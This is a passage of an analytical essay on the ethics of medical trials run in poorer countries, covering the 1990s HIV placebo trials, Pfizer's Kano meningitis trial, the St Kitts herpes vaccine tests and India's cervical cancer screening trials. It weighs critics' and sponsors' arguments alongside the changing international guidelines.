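Officials from the World Health Organization, the United Nations, the NIH and the CDC met in Geneva in June 1994 to design trials for poorer countries, and decided to compare short drug courses with a placebo. *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* (1998), which Spencer Cox wrote for an American AIDS activist group, reports that by early 1998 researchers had started 18 trials of ways to prevent transmission, involving more than 17,000 women in Africa, Thailand and the Dominican Republic. Some of the trials tested vitamin A or other cheap measures instead of zidovudine.

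The first of these trials to produce results was in Bangkok, where Thailand's health ministry and Mahidol University worked with the CDC. Between May 1996 and December 1997, two hospitals enrolled 397 women. Half took zidovudine tablets twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy and every three hours during labour, and the other half took a placebo. The babies received no drug, and the hospitals gave the mothers formula so that they would not breastfeed. The CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* (1998) says this course cost $50. *Short-course zidovudine for perinatal HIV-1 transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (Shaffer, Chuachoowong and colleagues, 1999) reports a final transmission risk of 9.4% with the drug and 18.9% with the placebo.

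Eighteen babies in the zidovudine group and 37 in the placebo group had HIV. If the women on placebo had received the long course, and it had worked as well in Bangkok as in ACTG 076, about 12 of their babies would have had HIV.

### The case against the placebo

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, two doctors at the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. Public Citizen had already written to the US health secretary, Donna Shalala, warning that as many as 1,002 babies would die because of infections in nine trials that her department funded. Their argument has four premises:

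- ACTG 076 showed that zidovudine prevents most infections, so researchers already knew of an effective treatment.
- A poor country needs to know how much of the benefit a shorter course keeps, and researchers can find out by comparing it with the long course.
- Researchers owe participants an effective treatment wherever they live. If local clinics provide nothing, that reflects what the country can pay, and doctors there do not think that nothing is the right treatment.
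- Both of the trials that the US government was funding at home gave every woman zidovudine or another effective drug, while only one of 16 trials in developing countries gave zidovudine to every group. Researchers were therefore applying a double standard.

They concluded that the placebo trials were unethical and that every woman in them should get zidovudine or a similarly effective treatment. They did not object to testing short courses. The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism* quotes Lurie as saying that researchers who aren't sure the short course is as good as the long one should "go ahead and compare those two".

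Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, supported them in an editorial in the same issue, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She pointed out that the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki promised the "best proven" treatment to every patient in a trial, including those in the control group. She wrote that replacing "best" with "local", though it looked like a small change, would let sponsors use poor populations for research they could not do at home. She suspected that researchers and funders were too attached to placebo controls as the textbook design.

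Angell thought that a placebo trial in a poor country could sometimes be justified. The same issue carried a placebo trial of tuberculosis prevention in Ugandans with HIV, and she thought this one defensible because experts had still doubted whether the treatment worked in such patients. She rejected the argument that a placebo was acceptable because Ugandan clinics did not offer the treatment anyway.

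Her most famous comparison was with the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left poor black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for decades. Two AIDS experts resigned from the journal's editorial board over the dispute. The comparison is apt in one respect, since defenders of both studies said that the participants would have gone untreated anyway, but it does not describe the trials accurately. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who also opposed the placebo design, objected that the Tuskegee researchers had deceived the men about their treatment. The women in Bangkok signed consent forms, and the trial was meant to find a treatment for women like them.

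Angell's first argument, from equipoise, also has a gap. ACTG 076 had proved that the long course worked, but the trials compared a short course with a placebo, and the CDC was right that nobody had tested that comparison. Most experts probably expected the short course to do some good, though they could not know how much. Angell's further requirement, that people in a control group must get the best known treatment even if the trial is about something else, does rule out the placebo. The case against the trials therefore depends mainly on what researchers owe participants.

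### The reply from sponsors and host countries

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, the heads of the NIH and the CDC, replied two weeks later in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that researchers should look for treatments that could realistically help the population they study. The long course cost far more than these countries could pay, and nobody had shown that it worked under local conditions. A placebo group, they argued, would give a definite answer about whether the short course was safe and effective there. They added that host countries had to support and take part in such research.

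Some researchers in host countries resented the suggestion that Americans were experimenting on Africans. Edward Mbidde, who chaired a Ugandan AIDS research committee, wrote to the NIH that Ugandans were running the studies on their own people and for their people's good. Time magazine reported that African researchers had looked for American sponsors because they wanted a course of treatment their countries could afford.

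*Clinical trials in developing countries* (Studdert and Brennan, 1998) describes other arguments that defenders used. They argued that a placebo trial needs fewer participants and measures the whole benefit of a treatment rather than its difference from another treatment. They also pointed out that ethics committees in both countries had approved the trials and that the women had agreed to join.

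Opinion in the host countries was divided. Some of the most useful criticism came from Praphan Phanuphak of the Thai Red Cross AIDS Research Centre, in *Trials in Developing Countries* (1998). He wrote that many Thai women who came to clinics early in pregnancy were never told the full benefit of the long course, and that staff persuaded them to join a short-course study meant for women who came late. If this was common, it considerably weakens the argument that participants consented, because these women still had time to take the long course, which worked.

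Phanuphak proposed a trial with three groups, which would receive the long course, the short course or a placebo. This would show whether the short course works better than a placebo and how much worse it is than the long course. But it would not reduce the number of women on placebo unless the groups were smaller, so it would improve the information more than it would protect the participants.

### Could researchers have used the long course instead?

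Researchers could run a trial in Thailand that gave every woman zidovudine, because one team did. Marc Lallemant, a French researcher then at Harvard, led the trial, which Lurie and Wolfe cited as a model. It enrolled 1,437 women at 27 Thai sites from June 1997 (Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues, 2000, *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission*). Mothers started zidovudine at either 28 or 35 weeks, and babies took it for either six weeks or three days, which made four combinations.

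The team stopped the shortest combination early because its transmission rate was 10.5%, compared with 4.1% for the longest. The three remaining combinations had similar results. NICHD's *Shorter AZT Treatment Reduces Mother to Child HIV Transmission*, a press release from the NIH institute that helped fund the trial, reports that long treatment for the mother and only three days of treatment for the baby cost about $200. Researchers could not have learned that the mother's treatment mattered more than the baby's by comparing one short course with a placebo.

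This design needed more women than the placebo trial, partly because it had four groups. By the usual formula, a two-group version with the same margin of six percentage points and the statistical power of the Bangkok placebo trial would need about 670 women, compared with the 392 planned for the placebo trial. That difference would hardly have stopped the US government. The placebo trial was not clearly faster either. Each trial produced its first decisive result about 21 months after enrolment began, although Lallemant's team had many more hospitals to recruit from.

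Every design put some babies at risk. In Lallemant's trial, the shortest course led to about 15 more infections among the 229 babies tested than the longest would have. The team had decided in advance that up to six extra infections per 100 babies could be acceptable in exchange for a cheaper treatment. The moral difference from a placebo trial is that these researchers did not know beforehand that the short course would be so much worse, while everyone knew that a placebo prevents nothing.

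A better objection to Lallemant's design is that it cannot directly show whether the short course is better than no treatment. A health ministry with $50 to spend per woman would still need to know this if the short course turned out worse than the long one. Public Citizen's *Statement Concerning an Ethical NEJM Study* (2000) replies that the short course's transmission rate of 10.5% was so far below any rate seen in untreated women that no placebo group was needed to show that it worked. This seems right for Thailand, where the Bangkok hospitals had recorded a rate of 24.2% in untreated women a few years earlier.

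Comparing new results with older figures can be misleading, though. The infection rate in the Bangkok placebo group was more than five percentage points below that earlier figure, for reasons the CDC could not explain. If the trial had compared an ineffective drug with the earlier figure instead of a placebo group, the drug would have seemed to prevent about a fifth of infections.

*Efficacy of three short-course regimens of zidovudine and lamivudine* (2002), known as the Petra study, compared three courses of the two drugs with a placebo in Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda, mostly in women who breastfed. After six weeks, 14.2% of babies whose mothers had taken the drugs only during labour had HIV, compared with 15.3% in the placebo group. Earlier African studies had put the risk at 30% to 45%, partly because they counted later infections from breastfeeding. Without a placebo group, the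 researchers might have compared their results with those figures and recommended a course that did almost nothing. The other two courses worked better, but lost much of their advantage by 18 months as babies caught HIV through breast milk.

The critics were right that researchers could learn what they needed without a placebo in Thailand, where the mothers used formula and untreated rates were fairly well known. Their argument was weaker in Africa. The long course was also impossible for a woman who first reached a clinic at 36 weeks, though researchers could still have given her zidovudine for the time that remained.

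### Can poverty set the standard of care?

The NIH and CDC called it "an unfortunate fact" that standard care at the trial sites included no drug to prevent transmission. On this view, the women on placebo were no worse off than their neighbours, and half the participants got better care than the local standard.

A treatment that a country can't afford for every patient may still be affordable for a trial. At $800 each, the long course would have cost about $160,000 for the whole Bangkok placebo group. Landes (2005), in *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*, notes that the trials' supporters argued that the local standard of care made the long course unnecessary, not that they were unable to provide it. The country's poverty is a good reason to test a cheaper course, but it does not justify a wealthy sponsor leaving the control group untreated. To justify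 that, the sponsor needs the scientific argument that the question can't be answered without a placebo group.

Landes goes further and argues that rich countries share responsibility for the poverty, because international lenders forced indebted governments to cut health spending. This may be a good reason for rich countries to pay for treatment, but it is less clearly an objection to a particular trial, since cancelling the trial would not have treated anyone.

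A standard of care that depends on money can also change quickly. According to Phanuphak, a university hospital in Bangkok stopped its own placebo trial when a Thai Red Cross donation campaign made zidovudine readily available. A standard that donations could change in the middle of a trial was never a medical judgement about what the women needed.

The strongest defence of a local standard is that participants' own communities stand to gain. This distinguishes the HIV trials from those in which a company tests a drug for rich patients on poor ones. The Bangkok result led the CDC and its partners to stop giving placebos in a sister trial in Côte d'Ivoire, and The New York Review of Books later reported that Thailand, Botswana and Uganda were setting up treatment programmes. But Cox calculated that even the short course cost about eight times what most developing countries spent on health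 care per person each year. Landes cites 2003 estimates that only 1% to 35% of people in developing countries had access to preventive care. A sponsor that justifies a placebo by the benefit to the host country should arrange beforehand for someone to pay for the treatment if it works.

### Would the trials have been approved at home?

The CDC's committee approved a placebo trial in pregnant women with HIV in Bangkok, though an American committee would almost certainly have refused to allow one in Atlanta, where the CDC has its headquarters. Harvard's committee considered a placebo design for Lallemant's trial, also in Thailand, and rejected it. Studdert and Brennan, who describe the decision as their own committee's, explain that another design could answer the research question. The committee had also heard that something like the long course would soon be widely available in Thailand,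 so it doubted that a placebo met even the Thai standard of care.

Two American committees therefore reached opposite decisions about placebos in the same country, so "the home standard" is less definite than it sounds. The Harvard committee never had to decide whether a local standard can justify a placebo. Studdert and Brennan wrote that they hesitated to predict what it would have decided without those two facts.

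If an ethics committee would refuse a trial in its own country, that is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove the trial unethical elsewhere. A Swedish committee would also refuse a malaria vaccine trial in Sweden, because Sweden has no malaria. Lack of money is different, since the sponsor can pay for treatment for the people in the trial. The Bangkok trial meets the first two TRUST criteria for ethics dumping, because it was a collaboration with a poorer country and the home country would not have allowed it. It meets the third if leaving the control group untreated harmed or exploited them. Given the alternative in Thailand, there is a good case that it did. The case is weaker for trials like Petra, where using a placebo showed something that other designs could have missed.

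### The placebo clause from 2000 to 2024

Both sides then tried to get their position into the international guidelines. In *Letter in the Lancet Responding to an Article on HIV/AIDS Prevention Trials*, Lurie and Wolfe (1999) warned of attempts to weaken the Declaration of Helsinki. In October 2000 the World Medical Association largely took their side. The declaration's new paragraph 29 required researchers to test a new treatment against the "best current" one, and allowed a placebo where no proven treatment existed.

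The science writer Hayley Bennett reports that the changes irritated people in rich countries, who thought it impossible to offer the same standard of care everywhere. In 2002 the association added a note that allowed a placebo even when a proven treatment existed, if there were "compelling and scientifically sound" methodological reasons or if the condition was minor and patients risked no serious harm. A sponsor of the zidovudine trials could have relied on the first exception alone.

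The 2008 revision removed that option by requiring both good scientific reasons and no risk of "serious or irreversible harm". HIV infection in a baby is such a harm. In 2013 the association clarified that this means harm from not receiving the best proven treatment, which rules out the defence that the women were no worse off than their neighbours. The 2024 revision keeps this rule in paragraph 33, so the Bangkok trial would very probably fail it today. The clause still doesn't specify that "best proven" means best proven anywhere in the world, which leaves some room for dispute. Under the FDA's 2008 rule, a sponsor seeking American approval does not have to meet the clause.

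The other main text is the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which are more detailed and written particularly with poorer countries in mind. The current version, from 2016, normally requires an "established effective intervention" for the control group. Researchers may give a placebo instead only if there are compelling scientific reasons and doing so adds no more than a "minor increase above minimal risk", a test the zidovudine trials would also fail.

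The commentary on the rule is less firm about countries that cannot provide the established treatment and want to test something simpler, such as a shorter course. It calls placebos in such trials controversial and says it is hard to see why a sponsor able to treat a serious disease would have no duty to do so. But it also lists what host-country committees should check in a proposal for such a trial, including whether the results would meet local needs and who would provide the treatment afterwards. A sponsor can still use this passage to argue from local conditions, as defenders of a hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau did in 2026.

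## Trials without valid ethics approval: Kano in 1996 and St Kitts in 2016

Ethics committees at home and abroad had approved the placebo trials of HIV drugs, and the dispute was about whether they should have. But when the American company Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children in Kano, northern Nigeria, in April 1996, no ethics committee had ruled on the trial. The same was true twenty years later, when an American researcher injected volunteers with a herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts.

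### The trial in Kano

Bacterial meningitis inflames the tissue around the brain and can leave survivors deaf, paralysed or brain-damaged. The 1996 epidemic was the worst Nigeria had recorded. *Trovan, Kano State Civil Case*, Pfizer's 2007 summary of its defence, puts the deaths at almost 12,000 in six months. Pfizer was developing trovafloxacin (Trovan), an antibiotic that children could swallow. An oral drug would have been useful in an epidemic, because injections hurt, need trained staff and can spread other diseases if the needles are not sterile. But injections of another antibiotic, chloramphenicol, were already an effective and practical treatment, according to *Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials*. The same article notes that Pfizer organised the trial in six weeks, whereas planning it in the United States would have taken a year or more.

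Three American doctors from Pfizer and four Nigerian doctors enrolled about 200 sick children at Kano's Infectious Disease Hospital. They gave half the children trovafloxacin and half ceftriaxone, an antibiotic the FDA had already approved. Five children died in the trovafloxacin group and six in the ceftriaxone group. The fullest public account is in *Rabi Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. The judges had to assume the families' allegations were true at that stage of the case, and no court ever tested them at trial.

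In a 2006 statement published by Pharma Manufacturing, Pfizer reported survival rates of 94.4% on trovafloxacin, 93.8% on ceftriaxone and 89.9% among the hospital's other patients. These figures count against the accusation that the experiment killed children who would otherwise have lived. At the hospital's ordinary death rate, about 20 of the 200 children in the trial would have died, and 11 did. But the figures don't show that trovafloxacin was "at least as effective" as the best treatment available, as Pfizer claimed. With about 100 children in each group, a difference of one death is compatible with trovafloxacin having a death rate anywhere from seven percentage points lower than ceftriaxone's to five points higher. The hospital's other patients are also a poor comparison, because the children in the trial had a doctor on rounds twice a day.

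The families also alleged that the doctors deliberately gave the ceftriaxone group too little of the drug, to make trovafloxacin look better. Pfizer replies that each child got a full first dose of 100 mg per kilogram, and that staff then cut the dose to 33 mg because the injections were so painful. It says even the lower dose was about 620 times the level needed to kill the bacteria, and cites a 2003 study, sponsored by Doctors Without Borders, in which a total of 100 mg per kilogram was enough. The study makes it likely that the children in Kano got enough ceftriaxone, but Pfizer could not have known its result in 1996. A dose that was too low would have harmed the control group and biased the comparison in favor of trovafloxacin, so an ethics committee would have asked about the dose before the first injection.

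Pfizer and the families also disagree about what the company knew of the drug's safety. Pfizer says that more than 5,000 patients had taken trovafloxacin and that two earlier studies had included children. The families say that nobody had tested this form of the drug on children, and that animal tests had shown damage to joints and the liver. Some of this disagreement may be over wording, since Pfizer's two studies in children measured dosing, while a Nigerian government panel found that children with meningitis had apparently never taken the oral form.

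### Consent without records

Pfizer says that Nigerian nurses explained the trial to parents in Hausa, the local language, told them it was voluntary and obtained their oral consent. The families say that nobody told them about an experiment. The protocol required staff to offer parents a consent document or read it to them, but the panel found no record that anyone had told parents or children about the research, as the Deseret News reported. Oral consent is reasonable where many parents cannot read, but without a record or a witness neither side can prove what the nurses said. Later versions of the Declaration of Helsinki require researchers to document oral consent and have it witnessed.

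The families' more serious complaint about consent is that Pfizer's team never told them that Doctors Without Borders was treating meningitis free of charge on the same hospital grounds. A parent who knew this could have refused the trial and still had the child treated that day. Pfizer's summary of its defence does not address this. The Kano trial was easier to defend than the placebo trials in Bangkok in that every child received an antibiotic, but the women in Bangkok had at least signed consent forms.

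### The backdated letter

Pfizer's evidence of ethics approval was a letter from the Kano hospital dated 28 March 1996, a week before the trial began. The principal investigator, Nigerian doctor Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, later admitted writing it after the experiment. Joe Stephens, who investigated the trial for the Washington Post, told Democracy Now! (2010) that when the FDA audited the trial in 1997, Pfizer called Dutse and said it needed a copy of the approval immediately, so he wrote, signed and backdated a letter. Pfizer then submitted it to the FDA, according to a Post article quoted by the blog Health Care Renewal. VOA reported that by 2006 the company had admitted the letter was backdated.

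In 2007 Pfizer argued that it had never needed the letter, because Nigerian law did not require approval from an ethics committee and neither the hospital nor the nearby teaching hospital had a formal committee. Pfizer may be right about Nigerian law, but that doesn't explain why it relied on the letter for years. The most likely reason is that the FDA sets its own conditions for accepting foreign data, whatever the host country's law requires.

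Pfizer's stronger evidence is a letter of 20 March 1996 in which Nigeria's drug agency wrote that investigators could legally use the drug. Pfizer also has a letter from the Kano health ministry, but the passage it quotes allows its staff to help treat patients and does not mention research. The panel concluded that the government had never authorised the experiment and called it "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug", according to the NZ Herald. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the drug agency's letter unless the panel thought the agency had no power to give that permission.

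Pfizer also attacks the panel itself, whose chairman had opposed the study and gave evidence to his own committee. That is a good reason to treat the panel's disputed findings with caution, but it doesn't affect the finding about the ethics letter, which both Dutse and Pfizer later conceded. The government never published the panel's report, and Stephens said that panel members had received death threats. The Post obtained a copy and reported on it in May 2006, ten years after the trial.

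### Fifteen years of lawsuits

A group of families sued Pfizer in a federal court in Kano in 2001. The authorities removed the first judge from the bench, the second declined the case for personal reasons, and the families dropped it in 2003. Other families had sued in New York in August 2001, and many of the Kano plaintiffs later joined them in the American courts.

The families relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over wrongs that violate international law. Congress passed it with offences such as piracy and attacks on ambassadors in mind. To use it, the families had to show that international law prohibits medical experiments without consent about as clearly as it prohibits piracy. They also had to show that the prohibition applied to Pfizer, a private company, so they argued that Pfizer had acted together with the Nigerian government.

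A district judge dismissed the cases, but in January 2009 the appeals court revived them by two votes to one. The majority relied on eight sources, including the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors, the Declaration of Helsinki, and a United Nations treaty that forbids experiments without free consent. Judge Richard Wesley, dissenting, objected that three of the eight were later than the drug trial and that private associations had written two others. He also argued that the government's alleged help, such as requesting the drug and assigning doctors, did not amount to helping deceive parents. Pfizer made the same argument in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009), which asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. A Harvard Law Review article, *Second Circuit Looks Beyond Complaint to Find State Action Requirement Satisfied* (2010), also criticised the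 majority on this point.

Wesley was right about the dates, but the UN treaty alone both predated the trial and addressed exactly this conduct. His objection about the government is harder to answer. If state-employed doctors gave children the drug without telling their parents, the state took part in the wrong, but only a court trial could have established whether they did. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the Justice Department advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case and noted that Pfizer did not dispute that international law bans such experiments when a state is involved. The Court declined Pfizer's petition in June 2010, and the two sides settled confidentially in February 2011, according to CRIN, a children's rights organisation.

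In May 2007, a year after the Post's report, Kano State brought criminal charges and sued for more than $2 billion. Nigeria's federal government sued for $7 billion. The appeals court noted that neither government asked for compensation for the children.

Pfizer settled with Kano State in July 2009. It agreed to pay $30 million for health projects chosen by the state, $10 million for the state's legal costs, and up to $35 million to participants, depending on the number of valid claims. Pfizer denied any wrongdoing, and the state dropped its civil and criminal cases. More than 500 people applied for the participants' money, although only about 200 children had been in the trial, so the fund's board ordered DNA tests to check their claims. Anyone who took the money had to give up any claim in the American courts.

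*Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial* (Lenzer, 2011) reported that the first four families received $175,000 each in 2011. Other participants sued again in 2013, complaining that Pfizer had narrowed the criteria. In November 2014, 18 years after the epidemic, the company paid final compensation to 14 people who had passed the DNA tests.

Pfizer's trial also harmed people who had no connection with it. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* describes how the trial had already made people in northern Nigeria suspicious of Western medicine before the region boycotted the polio vaccine. Religion and politics also contributed to the boycott.

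### How the Supreme Court closed the route

The families' case would probably fail today. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kiobel* that the Alien Tort Statute does not cover wrongs committed outside the United States. It ruled in 2018 that foreign corporations cannot be sued under the statute, and in 2021 that general corporate decisions made in America are not enough to bring a case over a wrong committed abroad. The families might still have got round these rulings, because they alleged that Pfizer wrote the protocol at its research headquarters in Connecticut.

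That argument lost its value on 23 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Members of the Chinese religious movement Falun Gong had accused Cisco, an American technology company, of helping China to track and persecute them. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create any new right to sue under the statute, reasoning that only Congress should create such rights and that these cases interfere with foreign policy. People can now sue under it over at most three eighteenth-century offences, which include piracy but not medical experiments. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court was shutting out nearly everyone who might sue over a violation of international law.

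The majority played down the loss by noting that the Court had never allowed a new claim of this kind, but it acknowledged that many plaintiffs had obtained large settlements. The Kano families were among those who settled without winning a verdict, so *Cisco* removed a source of pressure on companies. Some of the families had also sued under Connecticut's consumer and product liability laws, and *Cisco* does not bar such claims. Their success is still uncertain, because a judge may decide that the host country's law applies instead. The district judge in the Kano case did so and dismissed the claims, though the appeals court later told him to reconsider.

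### The herpes vaccine tests on St Kitts

William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, had made a vaccine from a live, weakened herpes virus. He hoped it would prevent outbreaks in people who already had the disease. Between April and August 2016 he gave it to 20 people in a house on St Kitts. Most were Americans with herpes who flew to the island several times for their injections, PBS reported. Halford's company, Rational Vaccines, ran the trial without an ethics committee or FDA oversight.

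St Kitts could not review the trial either, because nobody had told its government, whereas Pfizer had asked Nigerian officials for permission to run the Kano trial. After the news came out in August 2017, the St Kitts health ministry said the company had never approached it, according to *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island*. The country's chief medical officer promised an investigation.

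Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2017, could not remember American researchers running a trial abroad without an ethics committee before. "It may be legal to be doing it without oversight, but it's wrong," he said in KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. American law requires ethics review when the federal government pays for a trial or when FDA rules cover it, so a privately funded trial abroad can fall outside the requirement.

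Halford's co-founder, Agustín Fernández, said that Halford had taken the necessary precautions and that the participants faced little risk because they already had herpes. proto.life's *Peter Thiel's Investment in a Vaccine Company Isn't as Shady as People* (2017) is also more sympathetic to Halford, describing him as a dying scientist, desperate to find a cure, who had injected himself and his family first. Thiel, a technology investor who argues that the FDA holds back innovation, did not pay for the injections. KFF Health News later reported that he invested after the trial had ended.

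There is a case for letting adults with an incurable disease take such a risk if they understand it, and the participants in St Kitts were much freer to refuse than a parent in Kano with a dying child. But people who already have herpes can still react badly to an injected live virus, and no independent doctor had checked whether the risk was as low as Fernández said. Participants who fell ill afterwards had nobody outside the company to turn to.

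The trial also produced very little knowledge to justify the participants' risk. In October 2016 the company announced a "stunning" reduction in symptoms, based on 17 patients. The journal Future Virology rejected Halford's paper, partly because its reviewers were concerned about the lack of ethics review, according to the Caribbean News Service. Herpes outbreaks often become rarer over time without treatment, so improvement in 17 people would be weak evidence even in a well-run trial.

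In 2013 Halford had already injected at least eight people with a virus he had created, in hotel rooms near his campus in Illinois, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Herpes Vaccine Researcher Used Hotel Rooms To Experiment on People*. That broke American law. When he moved the work to St Kitts, he was doing abroad what his own country prohibited, which is ethics dumping under the European Commission's one-line definition. The TRUST criteria would exclude the St Kitts trial, because St Kitts and Nevis is a high-income country and the company had no local partner. The criteria are meant to protect poorer countries from richer ones, and the people at risk in this trial were mostly Halford's fellow Americans.

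### What home-country law achieved, and when

American law had one chance to affect the Kano trial before it began. According to the families' complaint, Pfizer could not export the unapproved drug until the FDA had a letter from the Nigerian government requesting it. Nigeria supplied the letter. The FDA's audit came a year after the children had left the hospital, and its main result was Dutse's backdated approval. In 1998 the agency approved trovafloxacin for adults only, so Pfizer did not get the approval for children that the families say was the purpose of the trial. (A year later the FDA sharply restricted the drug because of liver failure in some patients, and the European Union banned it.)

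The lawsuits in New York took almost ten years to settle. They probably also helped bring about the settlement in Nigeria, since Pfizer settled with Kano State six months after losing in the appeals court. But the state's own criminal charges also put pressure on the company, and it is difficult to separate their effect from that of the lawsuits.

American courts could reach nearly everything in the St Kitts case except the house. The company was American, and so were most of the participants, who could sue under ordinary state law, though not under the Alien Tort Statute, which is only for foreigners. Three of them sued Rational Vaccines in Illinois over side effects in March 2018, 19 months after the trial ended (Offord, *Recipients of Experimental Herpes Vaccine File Lawsuit*). In April, news broke that the FDA had opened a criminal investigation.

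By then Halford had been dead for ten months. According to the Illinois Times, his university said that it had not known about the missing ethics review and was not responsible, because the company had run the trial. Rational Vaccines survived, and three years after his death it was developing new vaccines through the normal regulatory process, as Bloom describes in *Rational Vaccines Continues to Battle Herpes, This Time According to the Playbook*. The publicity and the lawsuit may have contributed to that change, though a company needs FDA approval to sell a vaccine in the United States anyway.

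In both cases journalists told the public what had happened, and the participants got no help from American law until the injections were over. A rule requiring American sponsors to show a real ethics approval before they give an unapproved drug to anyone abroad would have applied to both trials before the injections began. It would have somewhat delayed Pfizer's trial during an epidemic that was killing people every day. That is a real objection, but ethics committees can review emergency research in days, and the children in Kano already had another treatment available. The objection does not apply to Halford's trial, because his patients' disease was not an emergency.

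## India's clinical trials and the tightening of its rules

American law came too late for the participants in Kano and St Kitts. A host country can act sooner by changing its own rules, as India did in 2013. India's regulator approved 529 drug trials in 2010 and 73 in 2013, although much of the fall came before the new rules.

Foreign companies began testing many more drugs in India after 2005. That year, a World Trade Organization agreement obliged India to grant patents on medicines, so companies had less reason to fear that local manufacturers would copy drugs they tested there. India also dropped a rule that had kept its trials of foreign drugs one phase behind trials abroad, which let its hospitals join large multi-country studies from the start. Cost also mattered. The trade magazine BioSpectrum Asia put the cost of testing a standard drug at about $150 million in the United States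 and almost 60% less in India.

Four of the most disputed studies in India in these years concerned cervical cancer. Three tested screening and one tested a vaccine. An American charity or government agency, not a drug company, paid for each.

### Screening trials with unscreened control groups

Cervical cancer kills more than 70,000 Indian women a year. Screening can prevent it by finding abnormal cells before they become cancer. Rich countries have long used the Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells from the cervix, but India had too few laboratories and trained staff to offer it to everyone. A cheaper method needs only a trained health worker and vinegar, which turns abnormal areas of the cervix white.

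Between 1998 and 2000, researchers began three trials to find out whether cheap screening reduces deaths from cervical cancer. The US National Cancer Institute funded one in the slums of Mumbai, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded two in the rural districts of Osmanabad and Dindigul. All three tested the vinegar method, and the Osmanabad trial also tested Pap smears and a laboratory test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. In each trial, the researchers taught the control group about cancer but did not screen them. Open Magazine's *Ethics on trial* reports how many women in each group had died of cervical cancer when the main results came out.

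| Trial | Women offered screening | Deaths | Women not offered screening | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 75,360 | 67 | 76,178 | 98 |
| Osmanabad | 100,258 | 144 | 31,488 | 64 |
| Dindigul | 49,311 | 83 | 30,958 | 92 |

Critics often cite the total of 254 deaths among the 138,624 unscreened women. Screening would not have saved all of them. If they had died at the same rate as the screened women in their own trial, there would have been about 165 deaths, so the lack of screening accounts for perhaps 90. (This is a rough figure, because it ignores differences between the groups.)

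*US-funded measurements of cervical cancer death rates in India* (Suba, 2014) argued that these women died to prove something doctors already knew. Suba, an American pathologist who had run a Pap smear programme in Vietnam, thought the researchers could have judged each test by how many pre-cancerous growths it found, instead of waiting to count deaths. He also doubted that policymakers needed the death rates. The World Bank had approved vinegar screening for the state of Tamil Nadu in 2004, years before any of the trials reported death rates.

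The investigators replied that a national programme needed evidence from a randomised trial that it would save lives, and that nobody had run such a trial of vinegar screening by health workers. Indian experts had projected that even with twelve times as many trained staff, Pap smears could reach only a quarter of eligible women. Johari's *Unethical cancer trials in India may have killed 254 women* reports that Surendra Shastri, who led the Mumbai trial, also defended the control group by saying that the standard of care in India was no screening. Defenders of the HIV placebo trials had made the same argument, and it has the same weakness here, because the sponsor could pay for what the health system could not. At Suba's price of about 80 rupees a test, one Pap smear for every unscreened woman in Mumbai would have cost roughly $90,000, not counting staff or treatment, while the National Cancer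 Institute's grants for the trial came to $2.6 million.

The scientific argument is better. In Osmanabad, the HPV test clearly reduced deaths, but the Pap smear and vinegar groups did not do significantly better than the unscreened women. Suba blames statistical bias, but the result at least suggests that nobody could assume a single round of screening would help in a poor district.

That argument became much weaker in 2007, when results from the Dindigul trial showed that one round of vinegar screening had cut deaths by 35%. The Mumbai researchers kept following their unscreened group and did not offer those women the test until 2012. Shastri said they offered it then because their own trial had shown that it worked. The Dindigul result seems to have been reason enough to offer it five years earlier.

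Consent was also poor. After Suba complained, the US Office for Human Research Protections found in 2012 that the Mumbai researchers had not adequately told the women about Pap smears or mammography (the trial also covered breast cancer). The English consent form described both as standard tests available at some Indian centres, but the form in Marathi, the local language, left this out. Shastri told Open Magazine that staff had explained the tests aloud, and that putting them in the form would have insulted the women. Chakravarthi (2025), in *Ethical issues in a cluster randomised controlled trial*, adds that the hospital released forms only in English and Marathi, although more than 60,000 of the women spoke other languages.

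The investigators in Osmanabad and Dindigul said they had told unscreened women where to get tested. Only 1,956 women in the Osmanabad control group and 951 in the Dindigul control group did so. Some of the others may have understood the advice but been unable to take a day off work. Still, such low numbers make it hard to believe that the women were well informed and had a real choice.

The American office did not find that leaving women unscreened broke US rules. It could not investigate the two rural trials because a private foundation had funded them.

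### The HPV vaccine project

In July 2009, health workers in Khammam, a district of Andhra Pradesh, began giving schoolgirls a new vaccine against HPV. Workers in Vadodara, in Gujarat, started a month later. PATH, a non-profit based in Seattle, ran the project with the two state governments and the Indian Council of Medical Research. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and the manufacturers, Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, donated the vaccines, which India had licensed in 2008. PATH wanted to learn how best to deliver the vaccine and whether families would accept it, so that the government could decide whether to offer it to all girls.

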